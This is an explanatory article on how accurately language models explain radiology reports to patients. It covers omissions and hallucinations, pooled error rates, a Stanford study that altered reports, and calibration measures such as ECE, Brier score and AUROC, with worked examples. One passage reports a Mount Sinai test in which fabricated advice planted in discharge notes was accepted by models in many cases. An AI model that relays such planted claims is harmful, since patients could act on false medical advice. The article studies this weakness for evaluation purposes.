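# Confident errors in AI explanations of medical reports, and whether patients can detect them

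## What happens when a patient asks an AI to explain a medical report?

Clinicians write medical reports to tell other clinicians what a test found. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, write one for each CT, MRI or X-ray examination, and pathologists write them for biopsies. Patients used to hear the results from the clinician who ordered the test. Many now open the report themselves, often before that conversation, and some paste it into a language model, an AI system that produces text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Within seconds, the model explains a page of terminology in a few easy paragraphs. Most of the explanation is right, but the errors read as smoothly as the rest, and patients usually turn to the model because they could not follow the original report.

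### Why patients see the report first

Patients in the United States often read a test result before the clinician who ordered it does, as the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality notes. The reason is mostly legal. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 restricts "information blocking", meaning unreasonable interference with access to electronic health records. Its rules have bound health care providers since 5 April 2021, according to *New study shows patients prefer immediate access to test results*, a post by ONC, the federal office for health information technology. Providers need not send results out unasked, but they must answer a request promptly, according to ONC's guidance in *Are actors (for example, health care providers) expected to release test results*. This is narrower than the order to release everything at once that people often describe. In practice, hospitals comply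 by posting each result to the patient portal, the website or app where patients see their records, as soon as it is final. A hospital that held back all lab results so that a doctor could look first would probably break the rules, according to federal guidance quoted by the law firm Reed Smith in *The rise and withdrawal of the Requestor Preferences Exception*.

In January 2022, the Mayo Clinic ended its 36-hour hold on radiology reports. *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* (Pollock, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) compared the periods before and after the change, using records of about a million outpatient examinations. Among outpatients who opened a report within a day of its release, the median time to opening fell from 4.9 hours to 1.1 hours. For those under 30, it fell to 0.4 hours, or about 24 minutes. These figures exclude patients who opened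 their reports later or never.

Pollock and colleagues cite a survey of 8,139 US patients in which 95.7% preferred to get results immediately, even if their clinician had not yet reviewed them. The American Medical Association, in *Refining rules on data release can prevent harm to patients*, reports a survey of 1,000 patients in which 65% wanted to speak to a physician before receiving life-changing results. These findings are compatible, since people may well want routine results quickly but want to hear a cancer diagnosis from a person. California and other states have passed laws to hold back some results.

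Patients in the UK have a legal right to their records under data protection law, and those in England can read many results in the NHS App. The app had about 41 million registered users by April 2026, according to Health Tech World's *Hospital patients can now view appointments in NHS app*. English hospitals tend to delay releasing results. At Barts Health, a London hospital group, radiology results appear 28 days after the clinical team approves them, according to its guide *Using the NHS app*. Essex's NHS board, in *Accessing hospital test results online*, set out a plan to release radiology reports 35 days after the scan. The delay gives a clinician time to call first, but the Health Service Journal found that patients had learned of a cancer from the app before any clinician contacted them, in *NHS App breaking cancer diagnoses before clinicians*.

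### Why the report is hard to read

A radiology report usually has four parts. The clinical history gives the reason for the scan, and the technique section records how the staff performed it. The findings list what the radiologist saw, organ by organ, including much that is normal. The impression, at the end, gives the radiologist's view of what the findings probably mean and what should happen next, and a busy clinician may read little else.

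Researchers commonly grade medical reports with readability formulas, which convert sentence length and word length into a US school grade. *The ethics of simplification* (2025) applied four of these formulas to 500 radiology reports and found a median grade of 13.3, roughly the first year of university. *A retrospective multi-institutional assessment of breast radiology and pathology report readability* (2025) covered 120 breast reports from two US universities. At one of them, the median grade on the widely used Flesch–Kincaid scale was 11.6, while the recommended level for patients is sixth grade. In the UK, the average reading age is about nine years and 40% of adults struggle with health material, according to figures cited in a review by Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*.

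A dictionary can explain the long words in a radiology report, but expressions of doubt are harder to interpret. *The rules of actionable reporting* (2026) describes radiological reasoning as probabilistic, and almost every imaging study leaves something uncertain. Radiologists express this uncertainty with hedges such as "probably", "suspicious for" and "cannot exclude", though some of them use the word "hedge" only for evasion, not for honest statements of uncertainty. *Are clinically unimportant findings qualified as benign in lumbar spine imaging reports?* (2024) counted such terms in real reports on the lower back. The most common group, built on words like "shown", "seen" and "identified", appeared 221 times, while "may be" appeared only 15 times. Much of the doubt is therefore expressed in phrases that a lay reader would not recognise as doubt. According to *Improved Diagnostic Confidence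 Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (2024), radiologists may hedge because the image is ambiguous, but also because they fear a lawsuit or want to soften bad news. The referring doctor may know the radiologist's habits and can telephone to ask, but a patient or a language model has only the wording of the report.

### An invented example

Here is a short CT report on an imaginary 58-year-old.

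> **Clinical history:** Cough for two months.
>
> **Technique:** CT of the chest without contrast.
>
> **Findings:** Solid 7 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. No enlarged lymph nodes. No pleural effusion.
>
> **Impression:** 7 mm right upper lobe nodule, probably a granuloma; cannot exclude early malignancy. Recommend repeat CT in 6 months.

Here is a plain version, also invented, of the kind a language model might produce. A *simplified report* is a medical report that a model has rewritten for a reader without medical training.

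> Your scan found a small spot, 7 mm across, in the upper part of your right lung. It is probably a scar left by an old infection. The glands in your chest are not enlarged, and there is no fluid around your lungs. You should have another scan in 6 months.

The plain version leaves out the radiologist's phrase "cannot exclude early malignancy". The original report supports every sentence that the plain version does include, and the measurement, the follow-up interval and the word "probably" all match. But without the missing phrase, the second scan seems routine, something the patient could postpone if work is busy or the copayment is high.

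This kind of error is an *omission*, a finding or qualification in the source report that the explanation leaves out. The opposite error is a *hallucination*, content in the explanation that the source does not support. If the model had added that the spot "has not changed since your last scan", that would be a hallucination, because the report mentions no earlier scan. A patient might question a hallucinated statement ("what last scan?"), but an omission leaves no statement to question. Readability formulas do not detect omissions, and may even give the explanation a better score for them, since cutting a clause shortens the sentence.

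Either kind of error can be trivial. Leaving the lymph nodes out of the plain version, for example, would have mattered little. An error is *clinically significant* when it could change the diagnosis, its apparent severity or what the patient does next. Omitting the clause about malignancy plausibly changes both how serious the diagnosis seems and what the patient does next.

### Rewriting a report, and answering questions about it

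Nearly everything the model needs to produce the plain version above is in the source text, and a radiologist can check the result line by line. Most of the research concerns this task. Alabed and colleagues reviewed 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports, and excluded studies that looked only at chatbot conversations.

Conversation is closer to what people do at home, and it is much more open-ended. The imaginary patient might ask whether the spot could be cancer, whether it explains the cough, or whether a holiday before the next scan is a bad idea. Four words in the report answer the first question, though the model may not use them. The report doesn't answer the others, so the model has to draw on general medical knowledge and on facts about the patient that it may not have, such as whether they smoke. There is no single source text to check the reply against, and rewording the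 question may change the reply.

The conversation can also correct a bad rewrite, because a patient who asks directly about cancer may get the hedge that the model left out the first time. But the plain-language version gives the patient no particular reason to ask.

### With a clinician in between, or without

Some explanations reach the patient through the hospital. At Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston, a tool from the records company Epic drafts a plain-language note while the clinician views a lab or imaging result, and the clinician can edit it before sending. By September 2026, the tool had helped staff write over 55,000 messages, according to Memorial Hermann (2026). Clinicians who started from a draft saved an average of nine seconds per comment. Such a small saving may suggest that they read the drafts, but the hospital did not report how often they corrected them.

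The other route is a consumer chatbot that the patient uses alone. This used to mean copying text or photographing a page. During 2026 the large companies began connecting their chatbots to the records themselves:

- In January Anthropic let paying Claude subscribers in the US link their medical records through a company called HealthEx, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026).
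- Microsoft's Copilot Health draws on records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and provider organisations, by the company's count in *Introducing Copilot Health*.
- In March Amazon announced that it would open the health chatbot of its One Medical clinics to all its US customers, according to Healthcare Dive.
- On 23 July OpenAI began opening record connections to adult ChatGPT users in the US, on free plans as well as paid ones, as it announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

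ChatGPT users can now tap a lab result to get an explanation without typing a question, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. OpenAI warns there that the feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

The distinction between the two routes is already becoming less clear. Oracle's patient portal, on general release in the US since August 2026, has a built-in AI that answers questions from the patient's own chart. Oracle (2026) describes guardrails against giving diagnoses or medical advice, and the portal marks AI-written text and cites its sources. Epic offers a similar assistant, Emmie, inside its MyChart portal. According to Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026), patients get "immediate, personalized responses", which means that no clinician has read them first. But the hospital's name is on the portal, so patients could easily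 assume that somebody has checked the answers.

### How many people do this

About a fifth of American adults use AI to understand test results or diagnoses, according to two surveys from 2026. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults around the end of February and found that 19% had used AI in the past year to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses, and that 13% of all adults had entered personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, into an AI tool. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 20% used chatbots to help understand lab results and 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. Neither survey asked about radiology reports separately, so the number of people who bring a CT report to a chatbot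 is unknown. Clinicians do see it happen, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Becker's Hospital Review in *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*.

Some patients turn to AI because they receive test results before they can discuss them with a provider. In the KFF poll, 28% of those who used AI for health gave this as a major reason. In England, people mostly described trouble getting an appointment, and one faced a 12-day wait, according to *AI in NHS care* (2026) by Healthwatch, which collects patients' experiences of care.

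Only 58% of people who had asked an AI about their physical health told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

The hedge in the CT report expresses the radiologist's uncertainty about the nodule, and a good explanation includes it. That uncertainty is separate from the model's confidence in its own output. A model can be highly confident, and correct, that the report does not rule out cancer.

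Researchers measure a model's confidence in two main ways. They can ask the model for a percentage or score (its *stated confidence*), or they can read the probability it assigned internally to the words it produced (*token probability*). Either measure is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. This match is called *calibration*. In a well-calibrated model, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. If a model answers 100 questions about scan reports with 90% confidence each time and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it gets 97 right, it is underconfident, which is usually less dangerous but could still send people to a doctor unnecessarily. A single answer can't show either fault, because even a well-calibrated model gets about one in ten of its 90%-confidence answers wrong.

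This scheme is hard to apply to a rewritten report. The report makes a dozen claims at once, so one overall score gives little information about any one of them. Token probabilities apply to the words the model wrote, so they don't directly measure what it left out. A patient at home normally sees only the prose, without a score, and it can sound equally confident whether or not it is well founded.

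The reader's confidence is how sure the patient is that they have understood and that the explanation is right. It can go wrong in the same way. *Reader calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often the reader, or the explanation they relied on, is correct. Someone who reads the plain version of the CT report will understand every word and probably feel that they have understood the report, but they will be mistaken about what the radiologist concluded.

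Polls measure people's trust in AI health information but not its accuracy. Among people who had used AI for physical health advice, KFF found that 69% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Kikuchi and colleagues found that only 5% of people who use chatbots for health rated the information not too helpful or not at all helpful. These ratings are hard to interpret because patients can mark an answer down for an error only if they notice it. One person told Healthwatch that ChatGPT had said their painful rash might be shingles, mild cases of which can go untreated. The eventual diagnosis was Lyme disease, which needs prompt treatment. People are less confident when asked directly about their ability to spot errors. In an earlier KFF poll on AI and health information, 56% of adults, and half of those who already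 used AI, were not confident that they could tell true from false in what a chatbot told them.

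## How often are the explanations wrong, and in what ways?

Clinicians who check AI explanations of radiology reports mostly find them accurate. The best pooled estimate is that about 7% contain an error and about 1% a clinically significant one. Results from individual tests vary widely, from no harmful errors in 60 reports to unsupported content in over 60% of summaries, because researchers used different models, set tasks of different difficulty and counted different things as errors. Nearly all the tests used models from 2022 to 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, so the published rates probably overstate how often a current chatbot gets a report wrong, though the kinds of error may have changed less.

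### The first test, in December 2022

*ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow* (Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) tested ChatGPT about two weeks after its release. A radiologist in Munich wrote three fictitious reports: a knee MRI, a follow-up MRI of a brain tumour and a follow-up CT of a patient with metastatic cancer. For each report, the researchers asked ChatGPT 15 times to explain it to a child in simple language, which produced 45 different explanations in total. Fifteen radiologists then each graded three explanations, one per report.

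The median radiologist agreed that the explanation was factually correct and complete, and disagreed that it would lead patients to harmful conclusions. Yet they marked at least one incorrect passage in 51% of the explanations and listed potentially harmful conclusions for 36%. A clinician can evidently rate a text as correct overall and still find an error in it, so the many later studies that report only overall ratings may miss such errors.

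Some errors came from medical shorthand. Radiologists write "DD", for differential diagnosis, in front of a condition they are considering. The brain report had "DD" before glioblastoma, an aggressive cancer, but one explanation identified the mass as a glioblastoma. Another described the mass as "small", although it had almost doubled in size. None of the 45 explanations indicated that it might be wrong.

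### The pooled error rate

Alabed and colleagues reviewed 38 studies published up to November 2025 and pooled 13 of them to estimate an overall error rate. They estimated that 7.2% of simplified reports contained something inaccurate, missing or fabricated (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 10.0%). The raw proportion is lower, at 4.5% (353 of 7,774 reports). The pooling method gives small studies more weight than their size alone would, and the small studies presumably found more errors.

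Two studies found 38 clinically significant errors among 4,037 reports, a rate of 0.9%. At that rate, a hospital that sent out 100,000 explanations a year would send roughly 900 that could mislead a patient about the diagnosis or its severity. The confidence interval is narrow (0.6% to 1.5%), but two studies are too few to show how much the rate varies between hospitals, models and prompts.

Clinicians gave the explanations an average of 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness, but only 3.93 for suitability for release to patients and 3.79 for absence of potential harm. Only three studies measured suitability for release and six measured harm, compared with 27 for accuracy, so part of the gap may come from differences between the studies. The gap is still plausible, because a radiologist may find nothing false in an explanation but not want a frightened patient to read it alone.

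Alabed and colleagues conclude that simplification makes reports easier to understand, by patients' own account, "while maintaining clinical accuracy". On average, the ratings support that conclusion. GPT-4 scored 4.77 for accuracy and the older GPT-3.5 scored 4.09, which is the main reason to expect better results from current models. But most of the studies were small and came from a single hospital, typically with three clinicians as graders, who could often recognise AI text by its style. Results also varied greatly between studies. No study observed patients using a model on their own reports, as many people now do.

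*Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, a narrative review, reports a somewhat higher rate of serious errors, with clinically relevant hallucinations and distorted qualifiers in about 2% to 7% of outputs. It also cites agreement between graders of only about 0.3 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With agreement that low, a different pair of clinicians could easily have found a different error rate in the same explanations.

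### What simple wording costs

Patients can ask a model to write at any school grade level, and *The ethics of simplification* (Lee et al., 2025) measured how this affects the content of radiology reports. GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) rewrote each of 500 CT and MRI reports 17 times, once for each grade level from 1 to 17. Ten radiologists then graded the rewrites of 100 reports they had originally written, giving up to five points each for meaning, word choice and grammar.

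At a grade 13 reading level, close to that of the originals, 97% of the rewrites scored at least 13 out of 15 points. The first statistically significant drop was at grade 10, to 89%, so Lee and colleagues concluded that 11th grade was the lowest level that preserved accuracy. But that threshold depends on the passing score they chose, and total scores had already fallen at grade 12.

Of the 100 rewrites at a 7th-grade reading level, close to the level recommended for patients, 20 contained an inaccuracy that could change the patient's care, such as whether to have follow-up or surgery. One original report described a new 2.7 cm lesion in the liver and recommended an MRI or ultrasound to check whether it was a metastasis. The rewrite mentioned "a new bump" and said the doctor needed more pictures. A patient who read only the rewrite might well skip the scan.

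Twenty percent is far above the 0.9% in the meta-analysis. Reading level can't fully explain the gap, because the simplified CT reports that Alabed and colleagues pooled also averaged about seventh grade. The prompt probably matters. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo only to "transform" the report to a given grade, and didn't tell it to keep every diagnosis and expression of doubt. The graders had also written the original reports, so they knew them unusually well, and an inaccuracy that *could* change management is a fairly broad category. In a more recent test, described in Mass General Brigham's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy*, GPT-4o simplified 500 brain and spine reports to a middle-school level, and two neuroradiologists found low rates of clinically relevant errors. So a model can write simply without losing the diagnosis, but a bare request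 for simpler words, which is what a patient is likely to type, seems risky.

### The kinds of error

Lee and colleagues classify the errors as omission, inappropriate generalisation and incorrect conversion. Jeblick and colleagues list misinterpreted terms, imprecise language, hallucinations, missed findings and vague locations. The two schemes use different names but overlap enough to combine.

| Error | In the report | In the explanation | Source |
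|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Mineral deposits around a neck bone, probably from a crystal disease | "Extra bone growth and hardening", with no disease named | Lee and colleagues |
| Hallucination | A growing mass in the brain | The brain "does not seem to be damaged" | Jeblick and colleagues |
| Misread term | An enlarged thyroid ("struma") | An infection of the thyroid | Jeblick and colleagues |
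| Overgeneralisation | Pressure on the spinal cord | Pressure on "the nerves" | Lee and colleagues |
| Wrong location | A slipped vertebra in the lower back | A slipped "neck bone" | Lee and colleagues |
| Changed severity | Brain metastases that have bled | Harmless spots of bleeding | Lee and colleagues |
| Changed certainty | No evidence of new cancer in the lymph nodes | Lymph nodes that "might have cancer" | Jeblick and colleagues |

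A single bad phrase can belong in several rows. For example, replacing "the spinal cord" with "the nerves" is vaguer and also makes the problem sound less serious, because damage to the cord can cause paralysis.

Omissions seem to be more common than invented diseases. *Assessing the ability of large language models to simplify lumbar spine imaging* lists ten errors that GPT-4 made with a carefully written prompt. Six were omissions, such as leaving out an earlier operation or the level at which the spinal canal had narrowed. The same pattern appears when a model only reorganises reports for clinicians, without simplifying them. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), an open-weight model sorted reports into templates, and radiology residents found unsupported content in 1.0% of the X-ray reports and 1.5% of the CT reports. Among the 50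 structured X-ray reports that least resembled their originals, the main problem was incomplete transcription in 31 and hallucination in 1. Among the 50 CT reports chosen the same way, it was incomplete transcription in 32 and hallucination in 3.

### Open-weight and closed models

Hospitals that cannot send patient data to an outside company can instead use an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run on their own servers. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* (Proff, Salam and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with the closed GPT-4o, all in their June 2024 versions. Two radiologists at the University Hospital Bonn wrote 60 fictional reports in German, and each model explained all of them under the same prompt, which the team had worded to discourage the models from adding diagnostic statements.

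Two radiologists then looked for errors that could harm a patient, such as an explanation that named primary liver cancer where the report described metastases. They found such errors in 10% of the explanations from Mixtral-8x22B, 8.3% of those from Llama-3-70B and none of the 60 from GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The difference between the models may also depend on the prompt, since the team tried only one.

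Twenty-one lay readers rated how understandable the same explanations were. GPT-4o scored 4.4 out of 5 and Llama-3-70B scored 4.3, a difference that could be due to chance. The readers therefore found the model that gave five potentially harmful explanations about as easy to understand as the model that gave none.

Extra training on expert examples does not remove the usual errors, at least in small models. *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) describes a project at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid based on 50 Spanish clinical cases. Three specialists in accessible writing, each with more than 25 years of experience according to the team's dataset page, *MEDICLARO CORPUS* (2026), rewrote every case in plain language. The researchers used the 150 rewritten texts to train and evaluate models from four families. In their *Scientific Reports* study,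 all four families produced oversimplified text, hallucinations and incoherent passages. The largest model had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), far fewer than the models behind the main consumer chatbots. The study is therefore a better guide to the kinds of error to expect than to how often ChatGPT or Claude would make them.

### A stress test with altered reports

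A good explanation can take many forms, so there is no correct version to compare it with. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, solved this problem by altering the reports. If a researcher changes "mild" to "severe" in a report, the explanation ought to change in the same way, and anyone can check whether it did. The Stanford team proceeded as follows:

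1. They took the impressions of 300 real CT and MRI reports and swapped terms in them, using a list of 247 terms that a radiologist had checked. The lightest edit changed one term and the heaviest up to 16. In a separate set of edits, they deleted up to three points from the impression instead.
2. Six models summarised the original and altered impressions for patients, once under a one-sentence prompt and once under a detailed one.
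3. GPT-5 served as an LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades the answers of others. It first listed each finding in the original and altered impressions, with its location, severity and certainty.
4. The judge then compared the summaries with those lists. It recorded whether the edits had come through, whether the unaltered facts had survived, whether the degree of certainty was right and whether the summary contained anything unsupported.

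One original impression described mild thickening of the gallbladder wall with no evidence of inflammation. The team changed "mild" to "severe" and "no evidence" to "cannot exclude". The summary then described severe thickening and inflammation that could not be ruled out, so it received full marks. In another case the team changed the enlargement of some lymph nodes near the lung from "mild" to "marked". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only that the nodes were enlarged, which was true of both versions but left out the severity.

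The team ran the models between June and November 2025. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, did best at preserving facts and certainty, but after term swaps the judge still found unsupported content in 28.1% of its summaries under the detailed prompt and 30.1% under the short one. The rates were about 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 42% for MedGemma (a medical model), and above 60% for the two smallest models.

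GPT-5-mini also failed to pass on 23.7% of the swaps in anatomy, 22.3% of those in certainty and 21.2% of those in descriptors such as "substantial", but only 8.1% of those in disease. Its explanations would therefore usually tell patients which condition was reported, but would be less reliable about its location, its severity and how sure the radiologist was. They left out the word "suspicious", which radiologists often use to raise the possibility of cancer, in 24 of 46 cases.

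These miss rates may be too high. A program recorded a miss whenever the judge's list of differences between the two summaries lacked a swapped term. It therefore counted a miss against the summarising model even when the judge had overlooked a difference or described it in words the program didn't match. Some of the swaps were also deliberately implausible, to imitate dictation errors and worst cases. For example, "embolus" (a clot) could become "atelectasis" (collapsed lung tissue). Real reports rarely contain several such errors at once.

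The hallucination rates are even less reliable. Two radiologists graded 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries, and their overall agreement was 0.53 on macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. The judge agreed with them about equally well, at 0.55 to 0.56. Paschali and colleagues call this agreement moderate. But on whether a summary contained a hallucination, the radiologists' agreement was 0.46, which is no better than chance. Two people answering that yes-or-no question at random, with the same share of yeses, would score about 0.5. The radiologists agreed more on whether a summary reflected the edits, scoring 0.61 on a question with three possible grades, where chance would give about 0.33.

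### Why 7.2% and 28% can both be right

The meta-analysis and the Stanford test count different things. In the meta-analysis, graders, mostly clinicians, found something inaccurate, missing or fabricated in 7.2% of explanations, by each study's own standard. In the Stanford test, a language model flagged 28% of explanations for including any finding, description or recommendation that was not in the impression.

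When the Stanford team sorted 100 hallucinations by hand, the most common type was unsupported follow-up recommendations, with 45. Another 15 were added reasoning, 12 were added expressions of confidence or doubt, and only two were invented diseases. If the plain version of the invented chest CT had ended with advice to see a lung specialist, it would count as a hallucination under the Stanford definition, because the radiologist recommended only a repeat scan. A clinician grading for accuracy might accept it as sensible advice. Leaving out "cannot exclude early malignancy" would not add to the hallucination rate, though it should lower the summary's score for certainty.

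The Stanford reports were also harder to summarise. An impression with 16 swapped terms may contradict itself, and a model may add something to make the summary coherent. When the team deleted points instead, which usually leaves a shorter but otherwise normal impression, GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate fell to 14.0% under the detailed prompt and 18.2% under the short one. The rate for unaltered reports might be lower still, but the judge scored only summaries of altered ones.

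The smaller sample suggests that the AI judge was less strict than a human. At least two of the three assessors (the two radiologists and the judge) flagged a hallucination in 66 of the 105 summaries, or 63%, more than double the judge's rate for GPT-5-mini in the full test. Radiologists who look for any unsupported addition apparently find many.

The better models of 2024 and 2025 probably made harmful errors in a few of every hundred explanations of ordinary reports. Harmless additions and lost nuance were much more common.

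### Errors that were already in the report

All of these tests treat the source as correct, but clinicians make mistakes too, and a faithful explanation will repeat them. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested how readily models accept false medical statements. They took real hospital discharge notes and added one fabricated recommendation to each, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. The team also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians.

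In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that the models accepted the false statement in 46.1% of cases when it appeared in a discharge note, but in 8.9% when it came from Reddit. Professional wording probably explains much of this difference. Adding that a senior clinician had confirmed the claim made the models more likely to accept it, while adding that many people believed it made them less likely to. But the discharge notes and Reddit posts contained different false claims, and the training data may have included debunkings of some of the Reddit claims.

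The 46.1% is an average over 20 very different models. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives the number of models as 20, although Mount Sinai's announcement mentions only nine. Across all three kinds of text, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while some small models, such as Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted over 60%. A patient who uses a leading chatbot faces a lower risk than the average suggests.

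The Mount Sinai and Stanford tests reward opposite behaviour. A model does well on the Stanford test if it relays whatever the altered report contains, even where a swap has made the report medically odd, but it fails the Mount Sinai test if it relays the planted statement. Ideally, an explanation would relay what the report contains and point out the part that looks wrong, but neither test was designed to measure whether a model does both.

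Models may also be unable to find the errors. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, June 2026) reported that both models failed to find such errors in radiology reports when they had no worked examples to follow. Some errors can't be detected from the text alone. If a radiologist dictates "left" instead of "right" throughout, the report is consistent, and only the scan or the patient can reveal the mistake.

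## How is calibration measured in health settings?

Patients rarely have a radiologist at hand to check an AI explanation. A confidence score could help them, or a hospital that sends out thousands of explanations, if wrong explanations got lower scores. Researchers test this by collecting a confidence score for each answer, marking the answer right or wrong, and comparing the two. Much of the research uses multiple-choice exam questions because they make this fairly easy.

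### Getting a confidence from a model

The simplest way is to ask the model how confident it is. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models to choose the letter of the correct answer and rate their confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) used two steps. The model first answered and explained its choice, and a second prompt showed it that answer and asked for a confidence score.

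Stated confidence takes almost no extra effort to collect, works with any chatbot and gives patients a number they can read. But the model generates that number as text, and the number depends on how the model uses the scale. The models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested mostly gave multiples of five above 80. Boie and colleagues warn that some of the difference between two companies' models may come from how each one uses the scale. The wording of the question could matter too. Boie and colleagues' second prompt asked the model to rate the "uncertainty" of the answer on a scale where 100 meant definitely certain.

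Token probability avoids the scale problem. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. If a model answering a multiple-choice question assigns 60% to the letter B, its token probability for that answer is 60%. Reading this number takes no extra computing, but the company that runs the model has to make it available. Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because neither offered token probabilities to developers in 2024, when the study was done.

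The method is also less suited to newer models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning usually reaches an answer before the model writes the answer letter, so the letter may get a probability near 100% even if the reasoning was shaky. Longer texts pose another difficulty. Perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, predicted errors less well than the probability of the letter alone. It reflects word choice as well as the choice of answer, so it can rise when the probability is split between "spot" and "nodule", even though both words describe the same finding.

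A third approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten replies choose B, the confidence in B is 80%. This needs no access to the model's internals, but ten replies take about ten times as much computation as one.

Free-text replies rarely match word for word, so a refinement called *semantic entropy* groups them by meaning first. Suppose the patient with the 7 mm lung nodule asks a chatbot ten times whether the spot could be cancer. Seven replies explain, in seven different wordings, that the radiologist could not rule it out, and three call it a harmless scar. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the semantic entropy is

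$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$$

where $p_c$ is the share of replies in group $c$. Ten replies with the same meaning would give 0, and an even split between two meanings would give 0.69. Another model usually does the grouping, which adds to the cost.

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect hallucinations. Bentegeac and colleagues consider it too expensive for clinical use and incompatible with commercial models such as ChatGPT. The second objection seems too strong, because the version described above needs only the model's replies. A more serious weakness is that the method can miss errors a model makes consistently. If the model left out the radiologist's hedge all ten times, its semantic entropy would be 0, the most confident score possible.

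### A worked example

Imagine that two models answer the same 100 questions about scan reports. Both get 78 right, but they differ in the confidence they give.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70 | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| A | 80% | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| B | 78% | 100 | 78 | 22 | 78% |

A *reliability diagram* plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. Model A has one point at 95% confidence and 86% accuracy, and another at 80% confidence and 60% accuracy. Both lie below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident. Model B's only point lies on the diagonal.

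*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces this diagram to one number. Researchers sort the $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Model A has an ECE of 0.7 × |0.857 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.125, which means its confidence is off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Model B has an ECE of 0.

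The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence $p_i$ and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum and a wrong answer at 80% adds 0.64, so confident errors cost more. Model A scores

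$$\frac{60(0.05)^2 + 10(0.95)^2 + 18(0.20)^2 + 12(0.80)^2}{100} \approx 0.176$$

and model B scores 0.172.

Neither score shows directly whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this discrimination with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

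$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{N_{\text{higher}} + \tfrac{1}{2}N_{\text{tied}}}{N_{\text{right}} \times N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance. Model A's 78 right and 22 wrong answers make 1,716 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 60 × 12 = 720 pairs, and the two are tied in 60 × 10 + 18 × 12 = 816. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (720 + 408) / 1,716, or 0.66. All of model B's pairs are tied, so its AUROC is 0.50.

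| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.125 | 0.176 | 0.66 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.172 | 0.50 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated and has a slightly better Brier score, but its confidence scores don't help find the errors. Suppose a nurse has time to check 30 of the 100 answers. With model A, the nurse would check the 30 answers at 80% confidence and find 12 of the 22 errors. With model B, the nurse would have to pick 30 at random and would find six or seven errors on average.

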